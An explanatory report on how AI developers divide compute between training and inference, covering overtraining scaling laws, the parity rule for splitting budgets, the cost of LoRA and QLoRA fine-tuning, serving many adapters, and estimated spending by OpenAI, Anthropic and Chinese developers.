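| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The largest range applies only to tasks such as programming and formal proofs, where a computer can test thousands of attempts with little compute. The pruning estimate comes from image models. Cutting a model to a tenth of its size, by removing 20% of the remaining parameters at a time and retraining after each cut, takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The search estimate comes from the board game Hex, where the trade-off between training and search disappeared as programs approached perfect play.

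As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut either training or inference computing about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, but techniques that work in similar ways would interfere with one another.

### How small to make the model

Overtraining has the best-developed theory. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

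Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

No model's loss can fall below E. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third as the number of training tokens, D, grows. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. For a given training budget, the researchers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. They followed this rule to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed much larger ones, and the rule was named after the model.

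The Chinchilla rule ignores what happens after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the T tokens that the model will process in use. They hold the loss fixed and look for the size that minimises:

Total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. It can instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. Training then takes roughly 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more, but inference falls from 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which cuts the total by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which cuts the total by 28%. Lighter use justifies less shrinking, so for the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion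 tokens of use, the best choice still has 6 billion parameters.

The Chinchilla rule chooses the model size that minimizes the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Training compute changes little near that minimum, so using a slightly smaller model and slightly more data reduces inference compute while adding almost nothing to training compute. Each further reduction in size adds more training compute. The table below applies the published exponents to models with the same loss as a Chinchilla-style model. Its last column gives training's share of total compute when demand is just high enough for that size to minimize the total.

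| Model size and compute per token served | Training data | Training compute | Training's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 1× | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4× | 1.2× | 62% |
| 39% | 3.8× | 1.5× | 50% |
| 30% | 6.9× | 2.1× | 39% |
| 20% | 26× | 5.3× | 23% |

Halving the model's size adds only about 20% to training compute, but shrinking it to a fifth of its size multiplies training compute by more than five. Under the formula, no amount of data can compensate for shrinking the model below about a tenth of its original size.

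Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to test very high ratios of training tokens to parameters. The loss was still falling at 1,000 tokens per parameter, and at 10,000 for the smallest model. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary runs predict, so the table's lower rows are probably too optimistic.

A low average loss can also hide weaknesses. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks, however much data they are trained on, because common tasks use up their capacity.

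A developer may run out of text before it reaches any of these limits. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) examines training that repeats a fixed supply of text. After too many passes, a model fits that text more closely but predicts new text worse. Beyond a certain amount of compute, training a larger model for fewer passes works better than training a smaller one for more passes.

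Developers now overtrain heavily, especially their smaller models. Llama 3.1 405B had 39 training tokens per parameter, about twice the Chinchilla ratio, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly 1,900. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had about 670 per active parameter and V4-Flash about 2,460, or 34 and 123 times the Chinchilla ratio. The comparison is loose for the DeepSeek models because the ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking relative to their Chinchilla size by about 42% a year.

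### Planning for many attempts at each question

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose model size, training data and the number of attempts per request together. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts on the same inference budget, so the developer has to weigh the quality of each attempt against the number of attempts.

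The formulas were fitted to 106 small models, none with more than 901 million parameters. One comparison used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. With the same training compute, a model with 37 million parameters could be trained on about 115 billion tokens, and one with 455 million on about 9 billion. The inference budget allowed the small model 27 attempts at each passage and the larger one two. The small model found the right word at least once for 49.9% of the passages, compared with 27.3% for the larger one, the best result among the Chinchilla-style models.

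The best overtrained model scored higher on all eight tests, although both kinds of model scored below 2% on three of them. Roberts and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on three tests, and the best overtrained model again scored higher. However, the ideal amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller with fine-tuning, because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

The scoring favours repeated attempts because it counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. A real user would need some way to identify the correct answer. Roberts and colleagues also set the training and inference budgets separately, so their method finds the best model for two given budgets but not the best way to split a total budget between them.

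### The cheapest division

Epoch AI worked out how to divide the total in its study of optimal allocation. Suppose that raising training compute by b orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lets a developer cut inference compute by a orders of magnitude with no loss of performance. The developer starts with X units of training and Y units of inference and moves s steps along this exchange, where s can be a fraction or negative. Its total is:

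C(s) = X × 10^(b × s) + Y × 10^(−a × s)

The slope of this curve is:

C′(s) = ln 10 × [b × X × 10^(b × s) − a × Y × 10^(−a × s)]

If X and Y are already the cheapest combination, the slope must be zero at s = 0, which gives:

b × X = a × Y

Substituting Y = b × X ÷ a into X ÷ (X + Y) gives the shares:

Training's share = a ÷ (a + b)

Inference's share = b ÷ (a + b)

The second derivative is a sum of two positive terms, so this point is a minimum and the curve has no other.

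In Epoch AI's first example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. The exchange is one for one (a = b = 1), so ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute to a tenth. The developer then uses 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101, and users get the same performance.

In the second example, training is more effective, and ten times as much of it cuts inference by a factor of 100 (a = 2, b = 1). Training should then take two-thirds of the total, or 200 units out of 300. If a developer that splits the 300 units evenly raises training by about 26% and cuts inference by about 37%, it gets the same performance with a total of about 283 units (roughly 189 for training and 95 for inference). The same percentage changes starting from 200 and 100 would raise the total to about 315.

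Small differences between a and b therefore matter little, since the best division is ten to one only if one of them is ten times the other. When the exchange is one for one, using twice as much of one kind of computing as the other takes only 6% more computing in total than an even split with the same performance, while a ten-to-one division takes 74% more. Developers thus have a strong reason to avoid extreme imbalances but little reason to correct mild ones.

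Growth in use should also increase the computing used for training. If multiplying the computing used for training by some factor divides the computing per request by the same factor, then the response to 100 times as much demand that uses the least computing overall is to train ten times as much and cut the computing per request to a tenth. Training and total inference then both grow tenfold.

Sardana and colleagues' results fit the rule, although they solved their problem numerically. In their 30-billion-parameter example, the savings they report imply that inference with the Chinchilla-style model would have taken about 2.1 times as much compute as training it. With the smaller model, inference takes about 0.75 times as much compute as training, so training takes 57% of the total. This matches the rule, because the Chinchilla exponents also give a ratio of b to a of 0.75 at that size.

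In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope used a looser version of this argument to suggest that pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference should each cost about a third of the total. Pope guessed that a leading model handles 50 million tokens a second for two months, and estimated its total use at about 200 trillion tokens, close to a rumoured 150 trillion tokens of training data. The Chinchilla rule would recommend only 2 trillion training tokens for a model with about 100 billion active parameters, so such a model would be overtrained about 100-fold.

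Under the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, an even split of compute between training and inference corresponds to about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, and at 100 times the ratio, training should take only about a quarter of the total. The formula may fit today's models and data poorly. It also ignores reinforcement learning, in which a smaller model needs less compute to generate rollouts.

### When the two kinds of computing have different prices

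The derivation assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference. In practice, chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training, and developers may use different hardware for the two jobs. In April 2026, Google announced its first separate TPU designs for training and inference, described in Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* and Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

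Despite this complication, the rule still holds if it is applied to money. With a price p for each unit of training and q for each unit of inference, the same derivation gives b × p × X = a × q × Y, so training should take a/(a + b) of spending. If inference costs three times as much per FLOP and the exchange is one for one, training and inference each get half of the money, but inference accounts for only a quarter of the operations.

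The model size that minimises total cost can differ considerably from the one that minimises total compute. Sardana and colleagues consider a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that serves 2 trillion tokens. It uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the compute-minimising model, but costs 36% more than the cost-minimising one. They assumed 50% utilisation in training and 1% when generating output. DeepSeek achieved about 35% in training and 14% when generating output with V3, so an efficient developer would probably gain less from training a smaller model for longer.

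### Unknown demand

A developer has to choose a model's size before it knows how many people will use it. Suppose doubling the training compute halves the inference compute needed for the same work, and the developer plans for 10 units of each. If demand is ten times what it expected, it will use 110 units in total, when about 63 would have been enough had it known the demand in advance. If demand is a tenth of what it expected, it will use 11 units instead of 6.3. In both cases, it uses about 74% more computing than it needed to.

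When demand is uncertain, the cheapest plan on average balances training against expected inference. Pope notes that a developer should lower its forecast to account for the chance that a model turns out badly and is never deployed. If that chance is one in two, a developer that expects a successful model to serve 200 trillion tokens should plan for 100 trillion.

Successful models would then use more computing for inference than for training, even if every developer planned perfectly, while failed models would use almost none for inference. Looking only at popular models therefore exaggerates inference's share of computing.

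If demand after a release is higher than expected, developers can also distil the model into a smaller one or have it reason more briefly.

### What users pay for speed

If two models are equal in quality, the faster one may be more useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The fast mode costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, quality and capabilities stay the same, so customers pay extra only for speed.

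A smaller model usually responds faster, which is a reason to train more than the rule suggests. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that this speed might attract more demand, although their calculation assumes that demand depends only on quality.

Speed also matters when choosing how to use extra inference. A long chain of reasoning makes the user wait, while repeated attempts can run in parallel and may add little delay for the same amount of computing. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight may not care about the difference.

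### When the exchange runs out

The derivation assumes only that extra training compute can reduce inference compute near the developer's current position. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, this exchange often works over a few orders of magnitude, after which returns diminish.

Training's best share of computing shrinks if extra training stops saving much inference. Suppose a developer has already distilled, pruned and overtrained its model, and ten times as much training would now cut inference by only 20%. The developer would then do best to devote about 9% of its computing to training. If demand kept growing, almost all the added computing would go to inference, because the developer would have no good way to reduce the computing each request needs. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to fail, though it adds that new techniques could let developers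 keep using extra training to reduce inference.

Using more computing at inference in place of training can also reach a limit. Ruiloba Portilla compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used and found that, in every period, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Once longer reasoning stops helping, a developer that wants better answers has to improve the model itself, which should raise training's share of computing.

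### Whether reasoning models have changed the rate

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, made it possible to use inference in place of training on many more tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Other comparisons gave gains of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

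The model has to write much more to achieve this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended reasoning mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Together, that is a 20- to 60-fold increase, or 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, in return for about one order of magnitude of pretraining. This falls within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks in 2023. Reasoning models therefore seem to have widened the range of useful exchanges between training and inference more than they changed the rate of exchange. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no benefit.

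Ruiloba Portilla's more recent comparison gives a similar rate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4.

These figures count tokens rather than compute. If the models with more training were three times as large, the gap in inference compute was only about fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The parity rule then gives training about 40% of the total, compared with 54% if both groups were the same size. Both shares are fairly close to half, but the comparison is rough because the models with more training probably differed in other ways too.

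The rate depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for inference, based mainly on charts that OpenAI published for o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his argument. Ord calculates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. That means a = 2 and b = 4, so the parity rule would give reinforcement learning a third of the computing used for the two combined.

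Epoch AI doubts the figure because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It also points to a newer reinforcement learning method whose scores rose more than twice as fast with added compute as an older method's, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope in Ord's estimate would make the exchange one for one.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that models use more computing partly because they now complete larger tasks. This part of the growth in inference is not an exchange between training and inference. An agent that writes a whole program has to produce more text than a chatbot that answers a question, however well its developer trained it. Under the parity rule, larger tasks are a form of higher demand, so they justify more training as well as more inference.

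### Experiments and better models

The parity rule balances the compute used to train a model against the compute used to serve it at a given level of performance. It doesn't explain why developers use so much compute on experiments. If final runs take a tenth of development compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and serving takes as much as the final runs, then development takes ten times as much as serving. An even split between all development and serving would therefore need a different explanation.

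Some experiments reduce the computing needed for inference, for example by finding a way to shrink the cache. A developer could treat them as another way to use more computing in training and less in inference, but it would be hard to estimate how much inference a given amount of training saves. Most experiments fail, and the successful ones can reduce the computing needed to run every later model, so the computing used for experiments can't be attributed to any single model.

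Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of inference at a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Better methods and chips can reduce the cost of both training and inference, whereas the parity rule describes spending more on one to spend less on the other.

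The rule also holds performance fixed, so it doesn't account for what developers spend on better successors.

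## Fine-tuning with LoRA and QLoRA

Companies that cannot afford to develop a frontier model can still fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a hospital's notes or a software company's code. If enough organisations did this often, it would add to the demand for training outside the large developers. How much it would add depends on how much computing each job takes, and the usual methods need very little.

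### Why full fine-tuning needs so much memory

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, as pretraining does. For each parameter, the chips have to store its value, its gradient (how a small change in the parameter would affect the error) and its optimiser state, the running records used to turn gradients into updates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

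Full fine-tuning commonly uses two bytes each for a parameter and its gradient and four bytes for each of the optimizer's two running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, that comes to 780 GB. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) give a figure of more than 780 GB in *QLoRA*. That would take at least ten H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. Running the same model requires only 130 GB for the parameters, plus some room for users' caches.

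### Training a small addition

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, it works as follows:

1. Freeze W, so that training never changes it.
2. Create two thin matrices, A with r rows and k columns and B with d rows and r columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k.
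3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product BA is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before.
4. Send each input x through both W and BA, and add the results: output = Wx + BAx.
5. Use the error to update A and B only.

The software also multiplies BA by a constant. The adapter consists of all the pairs of thin matrices across the model. A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them to full size, so the adapter can shift a matrix's output in only r independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would be enough, because learning a new task seems to require only a simple change to a model that has already learned a great deal.

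GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has attention matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million parameters each. At rank 4, the two thin matrices have:

(12,288 × 4) + (4 × 12,288) = 98,304 parameters

That is one trained parameter for every 1,536 frozen ones. Hu and colleagues adapted only two attention matrices per layer, which cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB because the chips no longer had to store gradients or optimiser state for the frozen parameters.

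### Storing the frozen model in four bits

With LoRA, most of the memory still needed holds the frozen model, which takes 130 GB for LLaMA 65B. Dettmers and colleagues developed QLoRA, which stores each frozen parameter in 4 bits instead of 16.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 64, scales each block so that all its numbers lie between −1 and 1, and rounds each number to the nearest of the 16 values. The parameters roughly follow a bell curve centered on zero, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the 16 values closer together near zero, which makes the rounding more accurate for most parameters.

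To reverse the scaling, the software has to keep a constant for each block. A 32-bit constant for every 64 parameters adds 0.5 bits per parameter. QLoRA therefore rounds the constants as well, which Dettmers and colleagues call double quantisation. Each constant takes 8 bits, and every 256 of them share a 32-bit constant of their own:

8 ÷ 64 + 32 ÷ (64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per parameter

The saving of 0.373 bits per parameter shrinks the 65-billion-parameter model by about 3 GB, to about 34 GB.

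Memory use can still jump briefly when a batch contains long texts. QLoRA handles this with paged optimisers, which move the optimiser state to CPU memory when the GPU runs out of memory and bring it back for the next update.

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to tune a 65-billion-parameter chatbot, Guanaco, in 24 hours on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna chatbot test, though the researchers warn that such tests aren't trustworthy. Pretraining its base model, LLaMA 65B, took about a million A100-hours, so tuning took roughly 1/40,000 as much chip time, ignoring differences between the chips.

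### Why the arithmetic falls by only a third

Cutting memory from 780 GB to 48 GB does not cut the arithmetic in proportion. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, counts the operations for an n-by-n matrix. The table gives the number of multiply-adds per token.

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the input by W | n² | n² |
| Carry the error back to the layer before | n² | n² |
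| Calculate the gradient for W | n² | none |
| All three steps for A and B | none | 6nr |
| Total | 3n² | 2n² + 6nr |

LoRA skips only the third step. The error still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter's matrices in earlier ones. Dividing one total by the other gives:

LoRA ÷ full fine-tuning = 2/3 + 2r/n

For GPT-3's attention matrices at rank 4, LoRA needs 66.7% of the operations of full fine-tuning. It saves less at a high rank on a smaller model, needing 79% of the operations for a matrix with 4,096 rows at rank 256. At low ranks, LoRA therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for full fine-tuning.

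QLoRA saves no further arithmetic. The software converts the 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits before each multiplication, which adds a little work.

| Method, for LLaMA 65B | Memory | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | more than 780 GB | 390 billion |
| LoRA | somewhat over 130 GB | about 260 billion |
| QLoRA | under 48 GB | about 260 billion |

The time saved may be smaller still. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's older V100 chips, LoRA raised the speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, which cut the time per token by a quarter rather than a third.

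The lower memory requirement mostly changes who can fine-tune a model. Suppose full fine-tuning would keep ten chips busy for an hour. At the same utilisation, QLoRA could do the job on one chip in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Someone who owns a single chip could then tune the model, but the job would still take two-thirds as many chip-hours as full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

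Thinking Machines Lab tested how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates (the size of each update) for every combination. It used one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning. At high ranks, the loss fell along almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve for a while and then fell more slowly, because the adapter had too few parameters for the amount of data.

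A rough calculation gives the adapter size needed for a given amount of training text. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a typical training text takes about 1 bit per token, so ten million tokens would need at most 5 million adapter parameters. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so rank 2 should roughly suffice. A rank-256 adapter has 700 million. The lab says it can't yet make accurate forecasts this way.

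The adapter also has to cover the right matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines Lab got much better results from adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, 250 million adapter parameters in the attention matrices did worse than 240 million in the feed-forward layers. Dettmers and colleagues had already found that LoRA needed to cover every layer to match full fine-tuning. LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so reusing the full fine-tuning rate gives a poor result. LoRA also loses more quality than full fine-tuning when each update uses many examples, and a higher rank doesn't fix this.

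Other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several, including one in which LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks. In another, with each run repeated 10 to 20 times and models chosen on separate data, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. In a study of Llama 2 7B, a rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, in which a model is trained on a large body of new text.

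Some of these gaps may come from poor settings, but Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in LoRA because it sells a LoRA fine-tuning service called Tinker (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Well-configured LoRA probably comes within a point or two of full fine-tuning on ordinary jobs and falls further behind the more a job resembles pretraining. That makes it a poor way to develop a new base model, however little computing it takes.

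### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

LoRA did best in reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. The lab attributes this to how little information the training provides, since a rollout of thousands of tokens ends in a single score that carries about one bit. One test used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters to store them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result.

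*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also reports that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when researchers trained LLaMA 7B on human preferences. *SRPO* (2026) describes a newer training method for reasoning. With that method, LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on problems from a mathematics competition and used about a third of the GPU memory.

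LoRA does not reduce the compute needed to generate rollouts. For a model with N parameters, generating a token and training on it takes 2N + 6N = 8N FLOP with full fine-tuning and 2N + 4N = 6N with LoRA, so LoRA saves a quarter of the compute. It saves a smaller share of chip time. If generation takes 70% of the time in each step, cutting the remaining 30% by a third saves only 10%.

### How many jobs would matter

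Suppose a company uses LoRA to tune a model on 10 million tokens, and the model's developer pretrained it on 15 trillion. The job's share of the pretraining compute is:

(4 × N × 10 million) ÷ (6 × N × 15 trillion) = 1 ÷ 2.25 million

The model's size cancels out when fine-tuning compute is compared with pretraining compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fine-tuning job takes about 11 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $23 at $2 per hour. It would take 22,500 such jobs to equal 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the model.

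Total demand is better compared with all the world's AI chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. The table shows how many LoRA jobs a year would use 1% of that capacity. It assumes 10% utilisation, since small jobs may use chips poorly.

| Tokens per job | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 billion | 180 million | 31 million |
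| 100 million | 160 million | 18 million | 3.1 million |
| 1 billion | 16 million | 1.8 million | 310,000 |

Models shared on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, give a partial count of the fine-tuning jobs people run. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models on the site and found about 191,000 documented links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day during the year, according to Constellation Research.

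At 200 a day, 73,000 Qwen derivatives appear each year. Even if each came from fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, which is surely a large overestimate, together they would use about 0.04% of the world's AI computing.

The count is too high in one respect, because many derivatives are quantised copies that need no training. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct derivatives when Laufer and colleagues collected their data, but only five were fine-tunes. Many of the derivatives that did need training may hardly matter. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, because the download data are noisy.

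In other respects the count is too low. Companies have little reason to publish models tuned on their private data, and people often try several settings before they keep one. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. But even with 20 unpublished jobs for every Qwen model on Hugging Face, all at the generous size, the total would stay below 1%.

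A few large jobs could easily use more computing than all the small ones combined, so any serious estimate of the total would need to start with the large jobs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 21% of Hugging Face downloads were of models made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and 16% were of models made by continued pretraining. A company that continues pretraining a model on 100 billion tokens and updates every parameter uses as much computing as 15,000 LoRA jobs that each train the same model on 10 million tokens.

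Fine-tuning services are not clearly booming either. OpenAI once predicted that the vast majority of organisations would develop customised models. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and it will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, argues that stronger general models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. That is plausible, but some of OpenAI's customers may move to open models and services such as Tinker.

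### More training or less

Nvidia takes the opposite view of fine-tuning's importance. In *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, a post on the company's blog, Briski writes that developing a model's derivatives could take around 30 times as much computing as pretraining the original. Briski doesn't show how Nvidia arrived at that figure, which may be the source of Deloitte's 30-fold estimate for post-training.

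Reaching the figure with LoRA would take 67.5 million jobs of 10 million tokens each, far more than the hundreds or thousands of derivatives that Briski says popular open models can have. If a model had a thousand derivatives, each would need 3% of the original pretraining compute, as much as full fine-tuning on 450 billion tokens. Briski also counts distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can take far more computing than a LoRA job. A few very ambitious projects might approach 3% each, but a thousand of them for one model seems unlikely.

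Fine-tuning could also lower demand for computing if it replaces training from scratch. Suppose a company drops its plan to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and tunes an existing 8-billion-parameter model instead. It saves as much computing as 375 LoRA jobs of 10 million tokens each would use.

It is unclear how often this happens. Without tuning, most companies that tune a model would probably have put their instructions in the prompt rather than pretrained a model. People also tune more when tuning is cheaper. Dettmers and colleagues tuned more than 1,000 models for their study, including some at sizes they say would have been infeasible with ordinary fine-tuning. Both effects are probably small compared with what frontier developers spend on training.

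Fine-tuning recurs for much the same reason that development does. An adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so a customer who wants the benefits of a new base model has to fine-tune again. OpenAI's customers may have no choice, because their tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the base model.

The larger effect may be on inference, because a little fine-tuning can let a smaller model replace a larger one. If a tuned 8-billion-parameter model can match a general 70-billion-parameter model on a narrow task, using it saves about 124 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, 2.6 million tokens of use save as much computing as a LoRA job on 10 million tokens takes.

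### Many tuned models on one chip

Running a tuned model with few users on its own chip would be expensive, because the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data from memory. With LoRA, many tuned models can share a chip because they use the same frozen parameters and differ only in their adapters. Hu and colleagues calculated that storing 100 tuned versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with LoRA, compared with 35 TB as full copies.

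An operator can run an adapter in two ways. One is to add BA to W once and store the result, which makes the tuned model exactly as fast as the original but commits that copy to one task. The other is to keep the adapter separate and calculate Wx and BAx for each request. This takes slightly more arithmetic, but the server can then run requests for different tuned models through the frozen parameters together.

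Suppose 25 customers each have a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and each wants one token. Reading 25 full copies of the model from an H100's memory would take about 121 milliseconds. If the customers instead share one copy and each has an adapter 1% of its size, reading the model takes 4.8 milliseconds and reading the adapters adds about 1.2, which is about a twentieth of the time in total.

*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which one A100 served 25 tuned versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to thousands of users. The software loaded each adapter when a request for it arrived, and moved adapters to slower memory or disk to free space. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports a system that can serve thousands of adapters from a single machine.

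Tuning takes so little compute that serving the model soon takes more. Tuning takes 4N FLOP per token and serving takes 2N, so total compute for the two is equal once the model has served twice as many tokens as it was tuned on. A model tuned on 10 million tokens reaches that point after serving 20 million, ignoring the pretraining compute that all the tuned versions share.

Sharing becomes less efficient as the number of adapters grows. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example in which each adapter takes 2 GB, so 500 take up a terabyte. Operators have to spread them across several servers and fetch them on demand. If a batch contains requests for 100 different adapters, each 1% of the model's size, the chip has to read as much adapter data as model data at every step.

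## What AI companies spend on each

Fine-tuning takes too little computing to shift the balance between training and inference, so the balance depends mainly on how the large developers divide their budgets. Most don't publish that division. Outsiders have had to work it out from leaked figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, from documents that two Chinese developers issued before going public and, since October 2026, from Anthropic's share-sale filing.

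A ratio above 1 in this table means that a company spent more on development compute than on serving.

| Company and period | Development | Serving | Ratio | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 | Leak, partly estimated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | about $8.4 billion | 1.0 | Estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025, with leaked Microsoft figures | $8.3 billion | about $11.6 billion | 0.7 | Leak and estimate |
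| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 | Leak, serving estimated |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than $4.47 billion | less than $4.47 billion | above 1 | Unaudited company filing, split from a press report |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 | Listing document |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 | Listing document |
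| OpenAI, through 2030 | nearly $440 billion | about $225 billion | 2.0 | Company forecast |

Auditors have checked OpenAI's total costs for 2025 and Anthropic's annual accounts, but the splits in the table for those years come from other sources.

### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI showed investors documents that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI amortised the research computing, which means it spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of actual spending. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the $5 billion in the table.

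The assumption affects the ratio, but not which cost is larger. Development cost 2.2 times as much as inference if OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research computing, and 3.3 times as much if it spread the cost over three years. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI finds the totals plausible because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money.

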